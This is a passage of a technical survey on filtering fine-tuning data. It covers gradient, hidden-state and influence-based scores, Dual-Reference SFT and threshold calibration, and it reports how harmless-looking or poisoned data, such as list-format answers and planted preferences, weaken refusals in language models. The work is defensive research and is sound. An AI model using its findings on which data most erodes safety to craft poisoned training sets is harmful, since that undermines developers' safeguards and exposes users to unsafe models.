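Checks on uploads can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that a job had failed because of violent content in the data. Her organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. It already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but this did not affect the check on training data.

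Customers cannot reliably use a public moderation tool to predict the result. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, another Microsoft customer said they had removed the conversations that OpenAI's tool flagged, but the upload still failed, with no indication of which rows were at fault. OpenAI customers reported similar failures in two 2025 posts, *Fine-tuning blocked* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. Nobody outside the companies can verify that these datasets were clean. The reports are consistent with OpenAI's 2023 statement, since a second system would sometimes reject data that the public tool had passed.

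### Reducing what the model learns from harmful tokens

An and colleagues found that guard models detect less when only part of an example is harmful. Deleting such an example would also lose its useful part. Their remedy, Dual-Reference SFT, keeps the example and reduces how much the model learns from its harmful tokens. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the usual way of training on prompts and answers.)

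The method compares two reference models. The safe one is the original model, before the new training. An and colleagues made the unsafe one by training a copy of the original on 2,500 harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They then ran both models over the new dataset and recorded the probability each assigned to every token of every answer. The two models assign similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe one assigns much higher probabilities to harmful text than the safe one does.

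If p is a token's probability under the safe model and q its probability under the unsafe one, the control value η is:

η = 1 − 4 × min(p / (p + q), 0.5)

It runs from −1 for a token that seems safe to 1 for one that seems harmful. The full training objective also compares the model in training with both references, and a parameter β sets the strength of that comparison. An and colleagues set β to 0.001, which is so small that the method comes down to multiplying each token's ordinary training update by a weight:

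weight ≈ (1 − η) / 2

Suppose a number in a maths solution has a probability of 0.60 under both models. Then η is −1 and the weight is 1, so the model learns the token as usual. If the first word of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 under the safe model and 0.39 under the unsafe one, p / (p + q) is 0.025. Then η is 0.9 and the weight is 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from that word. The researchers measured the highest η near the beginning of harmful answers, possibly because even a safe model can predict the rest once it has the opening words.

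The table shows results for maths datasets in which every example was partly harmful.

| Model | Attack success rate, ordinary training | Attack success rate, Dual-Reference SFT | Maths score, ordinary training | Maths score, Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% | 1.3% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2% | 33.3% | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% | 42.0% | 63.4 | 64.5 |

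Dual-Reference SFT worked very well for Llama-2 and only moderately for the newer models. In a more realistic test, where 1% of the examples were partly harmful, Qwen2.5's attack success rate was 16.3% with Dual-Reference SFT and 31.8% with ordinary training. The method was more effective when whole examples were overtly harmful. After training on 100 such examples, the three models had attack success rates of 1.8% to 3.9% with Dual-Reference SFT and 87.8% to 95.1% with ordinary training.

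Dual-Reference SFT also reduced the damage from harmless data. Training on the SAMSum chat summaries gave Llama-2 an attack success rate of 22.1%, and the method lowered this to 2.1%. Gemma's rate fell only from 24.8% to 13.6%, and its summaries became somewhat worse, scoring 47.5 instead of 50.7.

The extra computation is small. Training the unsafe copy of Qwen2.5 took 62 seconds on four H200s, in addition to the 52 seconds for recording the probabilities. In a test on Llama-2, training the unsafe copy on 500 harmful answers instead of all 2,500 gave almost the same protection, although 250 gave noticeably less.

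The method depends on the unsafe model having learned the relevant kind of harm. If an attacker uses a kind that was absent from its training, the two references may give similar probabilities, and the harmful tokens will then keep their full weight. The method would probably miss the planted hotel advice, because training a model on dangerous answers doesn't make it more likely to recommend one particular hotel chain.

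## Scores computed from the model that will be trained

Most of the filters described so far classify an example by its text. The text of a safety-degrading example shows little sign of harm, because the harm comes from how training on it affects a model. Filters for such examples therefore take measurements from a model. Some use its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Others estimate how training on the example would change the model's weights.

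### Where a guard model's ranking fails

A guard model can rank harmless-looking data too, because it gives every example some probability of being unsafe. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3's rankings with those of their own method, DataShield, which is explained later in this section. For each method, they trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-ranked. The table shows the attack success rates on the harmful requests in DirectHarm4.

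| Ranking method | Trained on the top 1,000 | Trained on the bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| DataShield | 91.00% | 2.00% |

The original model's rate was 12.75%, and training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 37.00%. Training on the 1,000 examples the guard rated least safe raised it much further, so the guard's probabilities carry some information even about data that looks harmless. But the 1,000 examples it rated safest also raised the rate more than random examples did, so a developer who kept only those would have got a less safe model than one who chose at random. Training on the 1,000 examples DataShield scored lowest left the model safer than it had been before training.

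The guard did better on Alpaca, where its bottom thousand gave a rate of 18.75%, compared with 36.75% for random examples. DataShield's gave 1.50%.

### A harmful anchor and a safe one

The two-sided score behind most of these methods comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What’s in Your “Safe” Data?*, who wanted to know which Alpaca and Dolly examples caused the damage that Qi and colleagues had measured. They took ten requests for help with illegal activities, each with one harmful answer and one safe answer, and computed the gradient of every pair in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average gradient of the ten harmful pairs is the harmful anchor, and the average of the ten safe pairs is the safe anchor. The score of a new example x is:

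two-sided score(x) = g(x) · g_harm − g(x) · g_safe

Here g(x) is the gradient of x, scaled to remove the effect of its length. Agreement between two gradients predicts whether a training step on one example will lower the loss on the other (see the section on task relevance). Training on an example with a high score should therefore make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. He et al. used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether a model is refusing.

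They then trained Llama-2 on 100 examples at a time, with five random seeds, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The original model complied with none of them.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest scores, both anchors | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest scores, both anchors | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest scores, harmful anchor only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest scores, harmful anchor only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

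The highest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 overtly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8%. Without the safe anchor, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and reversed on Dolly. Even with both anchors, the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than random ones, though the results varied widely between seeds.

Many of the highest-scoring examples had answers in list form, and He and colleagues tested whether the format itself caused the harm. They rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The attack success rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The content of the answers stayed much the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that format matters. It also supports the suspicion that list format, and not only similarity, explains the damage from Hsiung and colleagues' clusters.

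### The score worked through on four examples

Suppose a model has only two weights, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The harmful anchor is (0.6, 0.8) and the safe anchor is (−0.6, 0.8). The second numbers match because both anchors concern the same crimes, and the first numbers have opposite signs because the harmful answers comply while the safe answers refuse.

| Example | Gradient | Harmful anchor | Safe anchor | Two-sided score |
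|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list of picnic ideas | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.00 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| One-line answer about boiling an egg | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.60 | −0.94 | 0.34 |
| Account of a famous bank robbery | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Refusal to explain how to build a bomb | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |

The picnic list's agreement with the harmful anchor is 0.80 × 0.6 + (−0.60) × 0.8 = 0. Its agreement with the safe anchor is 0.80 × (−0.6) + (−0.60) × 0.8 = −0.96. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.96.

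A filter using only the harmful anchor would remove the bank robbery example first and the refusal second, because both involve crime. Subtracting the safe anchor cancels the effect of the shared subject and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. The refusal then gets the lowest score and stays in the dataset, which is an advantage over the anomaly and relevance filters that tend to remove refusals.

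Researchers often summarise such a ranking by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the picnic list is the only safety-degrading example of the four, the two-sided score has an AUC of 1, since the list outscores the other three. Using the harmful anchor alone gives an AUC of 0.33, since the list then outscores only the egg answer. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't help the developer choose one.

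### SAFT and the direction of greatest variation

Gradients take a lot of computation, and several later methods use hidden states instead. SAFT, the filter that Choi and colleagues compared with their simple judge, doesn't even need anchors. It takes one hidden state per example, works best with a middle layer, and subtracts the dataset's average from each state. It then finds v, the direction along which the centred states z vary most, and scores each example by:

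SAFT score(x) = (z(x) · v)²

The method assumes that harmful examples lie farther from the centre than benign ones and therefore largely determine v. The square gives an example a high score if it lies far out on either side. A version with several directions averages the squares. The developer needs about 100 labelled examples to set the threshold and the number of directions.

The test datasets were the mixtures of benign and harmful BeaverTails examples from the previous section. When 30% of the examples were harmful, SAFT's AUC on Llama-2 was 0.69 with a single direction. It found 59% of the harmful examples, with a precision of 54%. With 16 directions, it found 79% of them, but precision fell to 35%.

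Despite this moderate accuracy, filtering with SAFT made the trained model less harmful. When 25% of the training examples were harmful, 39.9% of the model's responses were harmful without filtering, 37.9% after removing the same number of examples at random, and 28.8% after filtering with SAFT. Helpfulness scores barely changed. When 30% of the examples were harmful, SAFT reduced harmful responses to 29.6%, slightly lower than the 32.0% from training only on examples labelled benign. Choi and colleagues think SAFT also removed some examples that were labelled benign but weakened safety.

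That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. In a dataset like Alpaca, which has almost no overtly harmful examples, the direction of greatest variation could reflect length or subject instead of safety. SAFT's results are therefore better evidence about overtly harmful examples than about safety-degrading ones.

### Choosing the layer most involved in refusing

Li and colleagues applied the two-sided score to hidden states from one carefully chosen layer. Their method, LARF, starts with harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, such as questions about how to "kill time". It strengthens one layer by multiplying its weights by 1 + α, counts how many of the prompts the model refuses, then multiplies the original weights by 1 − α and counts again:

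sensitivity = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

If strengthening a layer by 10% gives 70 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 30, its sensitivity is 40/0.1, or 400. Li and colleagues tried changes of 10% and 20%, kept the larger sensitivity for each layer and chose the layer with the highest. This was layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. Changes above 20% made many layers behave erratically.

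The score uses the hidden state h of an example's last token at that layer:

LARF score(x) = cos(h(x), h_unsafe) − cos(h(x), h_safe)

Both anchors are averages over the same harmful requests, with harmful answers for one and refusals for the other. DataRx's refusal score, described earlier, is essentially this difference averaged over all layers, with the sign reversed.

To check the choice of layer, the researchers used each layer of Llama 3 from the 11th upwards to select 1,000 Alpaca examples, then trained on each selection. The set selected with layer 13 was the most damaging. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39.0%. Random examples raised it to 18.5%, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to zero.

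Selecting damaging examples is easier than making a dataset safe by removing them. Li and colleagues tested removal on programming, medical and maths data with three models (the first section described some of these tests). Removing the examples LARF selected led to a lower attack success rate than random removal in eight of the nine cases and the same rate in the other. Four of those differences were between 4 and 6 points, and the other four were below 1 point and could be due to chance. Usefulness stayed within 0.7 points of the random baseline.

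### Measuring a shift towards compliance

Zhang and colleagues based DataShield on their finding that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more inclined to comply. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the model's hidden states over the tokens of each answer. The average for the compliant answers minus the average for the refusals gives the compliance direction v. An example's score is the shift along this direction from the answer the model would have given to the answer in the dataset:

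compliance shift(x) = [h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

If the dataset's answer lies at 2.1 along v and the model's own answer lies at 0.8, the shift is 1.3. An example scores about zero if its answer matches what the model would have generated, since training on it should change the model little.

Generating an answer to every prompt would take too long, so DataShield uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token in place of the model's own answer. Across seven sets of prompts with accepting and refusing answers, the average shift correlated above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. This supports the shortcut for averages over whole datasets, but it is weaker evidence for single examples.

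To choose a layer, DataShield measures how far apart the compliant and refusing answers lie along v relative to the spread within each group. It chose layers 14, 14 and 19 for the three models in which LARF had chosen 13, 13 and 18. The two tests are quite different, yet their chosen layers are only one apart in each model, and that difference may come partly from how the researchers number the layers.

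The first section gave one result of filtering with DataShield, for Llama 3.1 and the Alpaca dataset. The table adds results from the same test for two other models and for the Dolly dataset. It shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4 after removing the highest-scoring 20% of examples. SEAL is a learned ranking, explained later in this section.

| Model and dataset | Original model | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
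|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 66.75% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 42.50% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 55.25% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

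DataShield had the lowest rate in every row, but in the Dolly rows that rate was still more than four times the original model's. The top 20% evidently doesn't contain all the damaging examples. Examples seem to vary in how much damage they do, and Dolly seems to have a large middle group that each do some damage.

Some of the published comparisons appear to contain copying errors. For example, the three rates for He and colleagues' filter with Llama 3 and Dolly are identical to those for Qwen2.5 and Dolly with no filter. One of the two sets is presumably wrong, so the margins between methods are somewhat uncertain.

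Zhang and colleagues did not report how useful the models trained on filtered data were, which matters because some kinds of example tend to score higher than others. Brainstorming and open questions, usually with long answers, were common among the highest-scoring Dolly examples, while classification and information extraction dominated the lowest-scoring ones. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data could therefore make a model noticeably worse at brainstorming. The top examples also included at least one objectionable one, which explained how to fake a fever to stay home from school.

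The measurement has to include the answer. GradSafe, the rival filter that left Llama 3.1's rate at 58.25% in the Alpaca test, replaces each example's answer with "Sure" before computing gradients, so it cannot distinguish an answer that is a long list from one that is a single word.

### Subspaces shared by several models

A score computed from one model's hidden states may not suit another model. A second, unrelated paper called *DataShield*, by Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), combines scores from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. In each model, it finds the three most sensitive layers by strengthening and weakening layers as LARF does, then joins the hidden states of those three layers into one long list.

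The reference set has 100 harmful requests from 20 categories, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. LARF would reduce each group of answers to one average. Wu and colleagues instead keep the 16 directions that best represent each group, which together form a subspace. For a hidden state h and a subspace U, they measure:

φ(h, U) = squared length of the part of h inside U / squared length of h

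risk(x) = average over the three models of [φ(h, U_unsafe) − φ(h, U_safe)]

If 50% of an example's squared length lies in one model's unsafe subspace and 35% in its safe subspace, the example's score from that model is the difference, 0.15. The developer averages each example's scores across the models and removes the 20% of examples with the highest averages.

The test used four models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, that had no part in the scoring. Averaged over these models, two datasets and two sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 48.0% after training on all the data and 15.1% after filtering. It was 42.4% with random removal and 23.7% with SOT, the best competing filter. A measure of general usefulness fell from 68.1% to 67.7%, a smaller loss than random removal caused. However, the main results do not include the models' attack success rates before training, so it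 is unclear how much of the damage the filter prevented.

In that comparison, the competing methods' scores also came from models other than the ones being trained, which might have put those methods at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues computed those scores with the target model on Dolly, their own method still did best. Its HarmBench rate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 18.6%, compared with 28.0% for SOT. For Phi-3, the rates were nearly equal, at 25.2% and 25.7% respectively.

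They also tested which parts of the score mattered. With Qwen3-4B and Dolly, filtering by the unsafe subspace alone gave a rate of 37.8% on the HEx-PHI requests, which was worse than not filtering (34.6%). Scoring by the difference between two averages gave 19.3%, and scoring by the difference between two subspaces gave 7.6%. The finding by He et al. that a harmful anchor is not enough therefore also holds for hidden states. Adding a fourth source model improved the average by only 0.3 points.

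The same measurements can also identify parts of an answer to skip in training. This version splits each answer into short segments at punctuation, line breaks and spaces. A hidden state also reflects the text before it, so a harmless sentence after a dangerous one would still score high. The method therefore scores each segment by the largest rise in risk at any token within it. Training then skips the riskiest 20% of segments but leaves their text in place as context. The average attack success rate was 14.9%, almost the same as for removing whole examples, while usefulness was slightly lower at 67.2%.

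### Loss rankings, influence and learned rankings

The other family of methods estimates how training on an example would affect the model. The simplest score is the example's loss. A planted answer that contradicts the rest of the data should have a high loss, so a developer can remove the examples with the highest losses. Wan and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) and found that it gave only moderate protection and reduced accuracy. Loss is even less promising for detecting examples that degrade safety, because these can look as harmless as a numbered list of picnic ideas, and a model that often writes numbered lists will not assign a low probability to one.

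Influence functions ask how much an example changes the loss on something else. They extend the gradient comparison with a correction for curvature:

influence(x, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(x)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. One 2025 method for finding poisoned examples computes each example's influence on a set of texts before and after transforming them, for instance by reversing their sentiment. The influence of an ordinary example should change with the meaning. If an example's influence stays strong, the example may be poisoned, because a planted behaviour can depend on a trigger that the transformation left in place.

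*SEAL* (2025) learns the ranking from data. It gives each example a weight and solves two nested problems:

choose weights w to minimise the loss of model(w) on a set of safe examples,
where model(w) is the result of training on the new dataset with weights w

SEAL lowers the weight of examples that pull the model away from the safe answers, and the developer removes the lowest-weighted 20%. This comes close to measuring what the developer cares about, but it takes a great deal of training. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SEAL needed more than 100,000 safe examples and a new ranking for each pair of model and dataset. They suspect that a safe set this large contains some examples that degrade safety, which would distort the ranking. SEAL helped in all six DirectHarm4 comparisons above, but less than LARF each time.

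### Gradients for a million examples

He and colleagues' method is slow because it computes a gradient over a large model for every example. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, SimpleLoRIF, which computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks (layers of the kind LARF measures). The gradient calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop after these four.

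SimpleLoRIF then compresses the gradient of each weight matrix in two steps. A random projection first reduces it to a table of 32 by 32 numbers. The method then approximates the table by the product of two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each, so it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example x and a harmful example q is:

similarity(x, q) = sum over the matrices of [u(x) · u(q)] × [v(x) · v(q)]

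The developer only needs to rank the examples, and Reddy and colleagues argue that gradient similarity is enough for that, so their method does not use a Hessian. In a preliminary test with maths questions, they used the similarities to predict which questions a model had newly learned to answer. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little.

### Tracing harmful answers to insecure code

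The strongest evidence that gradients can link examples that look unrelated comes from insecure code. Training on code with security flaws can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, as a later section discusses. Reddy and colleagues used two models that already had this problem, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by their average similarity to those answers.

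The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. For Mistral, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one nearly 87% of the time, even though the harmful answers contained no code. The link was weak for Qwen, where the insecure example scored higher about 60% of the time.

Both results come from models already trained on the insecure code, so they show that a developer can trace damage to its source after it has happened. A developer screening a new dataset has neither a damaged model nor its harmful answers, so the AUC for screening could be lower.

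### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues screened Tülu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They computed the gradients with a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. To limit the number of comparisons, they grouped 43,469 harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF into clusters and compared each example with the centre of each cluster. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the harmful answers and called the resulting dataset SafeTulu.

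They trained three models on it, with three random seeds each. For comparison, they also had a larger model, Qwen 3 8B, rate each example on a detailed safety scale from 0 to 5, and removed the 20% it rated worst. The table shows the success rates of GCG, an automated attack that adds a specially computed string of characters to each harmful request.

| Trained model | All of Tülu 3 | Filtered by judge | SafeTulu |
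|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. For Olmo, the relative reduction was about 15%. SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for a second attack, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores on general knowledge, programming, maths and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on the full dataset.

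Filtering with the judge had almost no benefit, even though the judge had about 13 times as many parameters as the model that supplied the gradients. The two filters also removed different data. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of the examples from each of three maths collections, while SimpleLoRIF removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%.

Among the maths examples, SimpleLoRIF tended to remove Python error messages and word problems solved step by step in prose, and to keep explicit algebra. It also removed many simple requests to write a Python function, possibly because short, direct tasks reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". A simple test would be to remove only the examples with error messages, train on the rest and measure whether the attack success rate falls.

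SimpleLoRIF uses only harmful anchors, an approach that failed in tests by He and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Yet Reddy and colleagues report that SimpleLoRIF outperformed the two-sided gradient filter. It also uses whole answers instead of the first ten tokens, and many cluster centres instead of one average. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the reason for the better result is unresolved. Adding safe anchors to SimpleLoRIF might improve it further.

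### What each method needs

| Method | Reference data | Use on other models | Usefulness after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradients (He and colleagues) | 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful and a safe answer | Examples chosen with a 7B model also damaged the 13B version | Similar on school maths |
| SAFT (Choi and colleagues) | 100 labelled examples to set the threshold | Scores computed separately for each model | Similar |
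| LARF (Li and colleagues) | Harmful requests with both answers, plus prompts that models wrongly refuse | Also effective on larger models | Within 0.7 points of random removal |
| DataShield (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 harmful requests with both answers | Scores computed separately for each model | Not reported |
| DataShield (Wu and colleagues) | 100 harmful requests with both answers, plus 110 prompts that models may wrongly refuse | Effective on four models not used for scoring | 0.4 points lower |
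| SimpleLoRIF (Reddy and colleagues) | 43,469 harmful answers | Scores from a 0.6B model helped three other models | Mostly similar |

Most of these reference sets are small enough for a developer to check by hand. They also seem to generalise, since He and colleagues' ten requests all concerned illegal activities while their test covered many kinds of harm. All of the methods would probably miss the planted hotel advice, because it has nothing to do with complying or refusing.

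The methods differ more in running time. Zhang and colleagues timed them on 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3. On one GPU, LARF took about 10 minutes, their own DataShield 30 minutes, and the two-sided gradient score three and a half hours. SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs. On 14,000 Dolly examples with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Wu and colleagues' method took 64 minutes and LARF took 133. Their method was faster because it never runs the large model.

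SimpleLoRIF processed all of Tülu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 0.03 processor-seconds per example. The older gradient method took about 1.3 seconds per example in Zhang and colleagues' test. Much of this fortyfold difference is probably because SimpleLoRIF ran on faster processors and used a model about a thirteenth of the size.

Scoring with a different model also helps customers of hosted fine-tuning services, who usually have no access to the model's weights and so cannot compute its hidden states or gradients. They can score the examples with a small open model and upload the filtered data.

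Because a ranking from one model can help screen data for another, the examples that degrade safety must overlap considerably between models. The rankings still differ, however, with point-by-point answers making up 87% of LARF's top thousand Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1 but only 52% for Llama 3, compared with about 28% of Alpaca as a whole. Reddy and colleagues also found that similarities computed in one damaged model did not always carry over to another model's harmful answers.

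### Compromised and larger models

A score that relies on a model's safety training works only if that training is still effective. *GradShield* (2026), another filter that estimates the effect of training, fails when its reference model is already compromised. A developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could run into this problem without noticing, because each round may weaken the refusals that the next round's scores depend on. Computing the scores with a trusted original model avoids the problem if the scores still apply to the version being trained.

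The other open question is whether these results hold for larger models. Most of the models in these filtering tests have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 27 billion. If a small model supplies the scores, the computation need not grow with the size of the trained model. But it is unknown whether the ranking from a model with 0.6 billion parameters would still identify the right examples for a model several hundred times larger.

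## Thresholds, false alarms and combined filters

The usual way to set a filter's threshold is to run it on clean data and pick the score at which the filter wrongly removes only an acceptable share of the examples. This works as long as the new data resemble the clean data.

### Setting a threshold on clean data

The developer chooses a target false positive rate, say 5%, and scores a calibration set of examples known to be clean. Suppose the set has 1,000 examples and high scores are suspicious. The developer puts the threshold just below the 50th highest score, so that the filter flags 50 of the 1,000, or 5%.

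A low target for the false positive rate requires a large calibration set. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, only ten examples lie above the threshold, and the filter's false positive rate on new data of the same kind could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

This procedure uses no bad examples, so it doesn't measure how many the filter will catch. It also assumes that good examples in the new dataset score like those in the calibration set. Suppose the threshold is set at 0.30 because only 5% of a set of general questions score above it. If half of the legal questions in the new dataset score above 0.30 because legal language is unusual, the filter will remove that half.

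A developer can check for this by comparing each source's removal rate with the target. If a filter with a 5% target removes 6% of most sources but 45% of one, either that source is heavily poisoned or the calibration does not fit it. Reading 50 of the removed examples will often show which. A removal rate close to the target does not show that the filter works, because it may not be separating bad examples from good ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency test flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and 4.1% to 5.1% of four datasets that consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

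### Three filters and a random control

*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared three filters with random removal. It came from LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI, and had not yet been peer reviewed.

The first filter was a word-frequency test with a target false positive rate of 5%. The second was a neighbour test that used the contrast score on embeddings from a small BERT text encoder, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Both used Alpaca as the reference set and Dolly as the calibration set. The third was a judge, GPT-5-mini, which listed suspicious themes in a sample of up to 1,000 examples and then checked every example against the list. The control removed 10% of the data at random.

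The researchers tested the filters on two instruction-tuning datasets and three sets of prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores a grader gives its answers. The poison was meant to make the trained model favour turkeys or the United Kingdom. Every example in the instruction-tuning datasets was poisoned. The reinforcement-learning sets had 500 prompts each. In the turkey set and the handwritten UK set, 25% of the prompts were poisoned, and in the UK set taken from Alpaca, 50% were. The table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate for sets that included clean examples.

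| Filter | Instruction tuning, turkeys | Instruction tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK (handwritten) | Reinforcement learning, UK (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Judge | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word test | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Neighbour test | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

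On the instruction-tuning data, the filters caught 2% to 16% of the poison, compared with 10% for random removal. Only the neighbour test on the turkey dataset beat random removal, and it may have been responding to the length of the answers, which were much shorter than Alpaca's. Removing 16% of an entirely poisoned dataset also leaves only poisoned examples. Models trained on the filtered data favoured turkeys and the UK about as much as models trained on the unfiltered data.

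The neighbour test gave the best result, catching 68% of the turkey prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. In a set of 500, that means catching about 85 of the 125 poisoned prompts and wrongly flagging about four good ones. The turkey prompts formed a tight group, which is the pattern the contrast score is designed to find. The same test caught only 6% of the handwritten UK prompts, so a developer who had tried it on one subject would have badly misjudged how it would do on another.

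Draganov and colleagues also trained models on the filtered reinforcement-learning prompts, then asked them 50 questions with a choice between the favoured subject and an alternative. On the turkey prompts, the filters reduced the preference more than random removal did. On the UK prompts, the filters did no better than random removal overall, and the results had little to do with how much poison each filter had caught. With the handwritten set, the model chose the UK 31% of the time after random removal and 14% of the time after filtering with the judge, although both had removed 7% of the poison. The researchers could not rule out that random variation in training explained the differences.

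### False alarms on refusals

The experiment in *Insider Training* that is most useful to developers applied the word test and the neighbour test to a clean dataset of harmful prompts, of the kind used to teach a model to refuse. The dataset contained no poison, so every example the tests flagged was a false alarm. Draganov and colleagues kept Alpaca as the reference set and Dolly as the calibration set.

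| Target false positive rate | Neighbour test | Word test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

Draganov and colleagues considered the neighbour test's false positive rate roughly on target. That is fair for the 5% and 10% settings, but at 1% the rate was more than three times the target.

The word test probably failed so abruptly because it flags every example that contains a suspicious word. Suppose "illegal" is 20 times as common in the refusal data as in Alpaca and appears in most of the prompts. The word has no effect at a threshold of 21, but lowering the threshold to 19 makes the filter remove most of the dataset. Dolly contains few such words, so calibrating on Dolly doesn't reveal this jump.

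Both tests measure how much a dataset differs from ordinary instructions. Data that teach refusals differ because they contain many requests about weapons, fraud and drugs, so a developer who screens a safety dataset with these tests could delete many of the examples that would have made the model safe.

The danger is greatest when the developer screens each source separately, as Draganov and colleagues did. If refusals made up only 1% of a larger dataset, their typical words would be much rarer overall, and the word test would probably flag fewer of them. The 77.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many refusals the test would remove from a mixed dataset.

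Besides adding refusals to the reference set, a developer can calibrate a threshold on each of several clean datasets, including one of refusals, and use the most lenient. If a 5% false positive target gives thresholds of 0.12 for general questions, 0.18 for medical questions and 0.31 for refusals, using 0.31 keeps the rate at or below 5% for all three, but the filter will catch fewer bad examples. A separate threshold for each kind of data avoids some of that loss, if the developer can reliably tell the kinds apart.

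### The arithmetic of two filters

If no single filter catches enough bad examples, a developer can combine two. Suppose filter A has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, while filter B has rates of 50% and 3%. The developer can remove everything that either filter flags, or only what both flag.

A filter that catches 60% of bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of good ones can be combined with one that catches 50% and wrongly flags 3%. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% of bad examples (0.40 × 0.50), so removing everything that either flags catches 80%. It also removes about 7.9% of good examples, since both filters pass 92.15% of them (0.95 × 0.97). Removing only what both flag catches 30% of bad examples (0.60 × 0.50) and removes 0.15% of good ones (0.05 × 0.03).

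In practice, filters tend to make the same mistakes. An unusual medical question may be far from the reference data and also contain an alarming word. The correlation φ measures this overlap and is 0 for independent filters. If the filters flag a given kind of example with probabilities p and q, then:

probability that both flag it = pq + φ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

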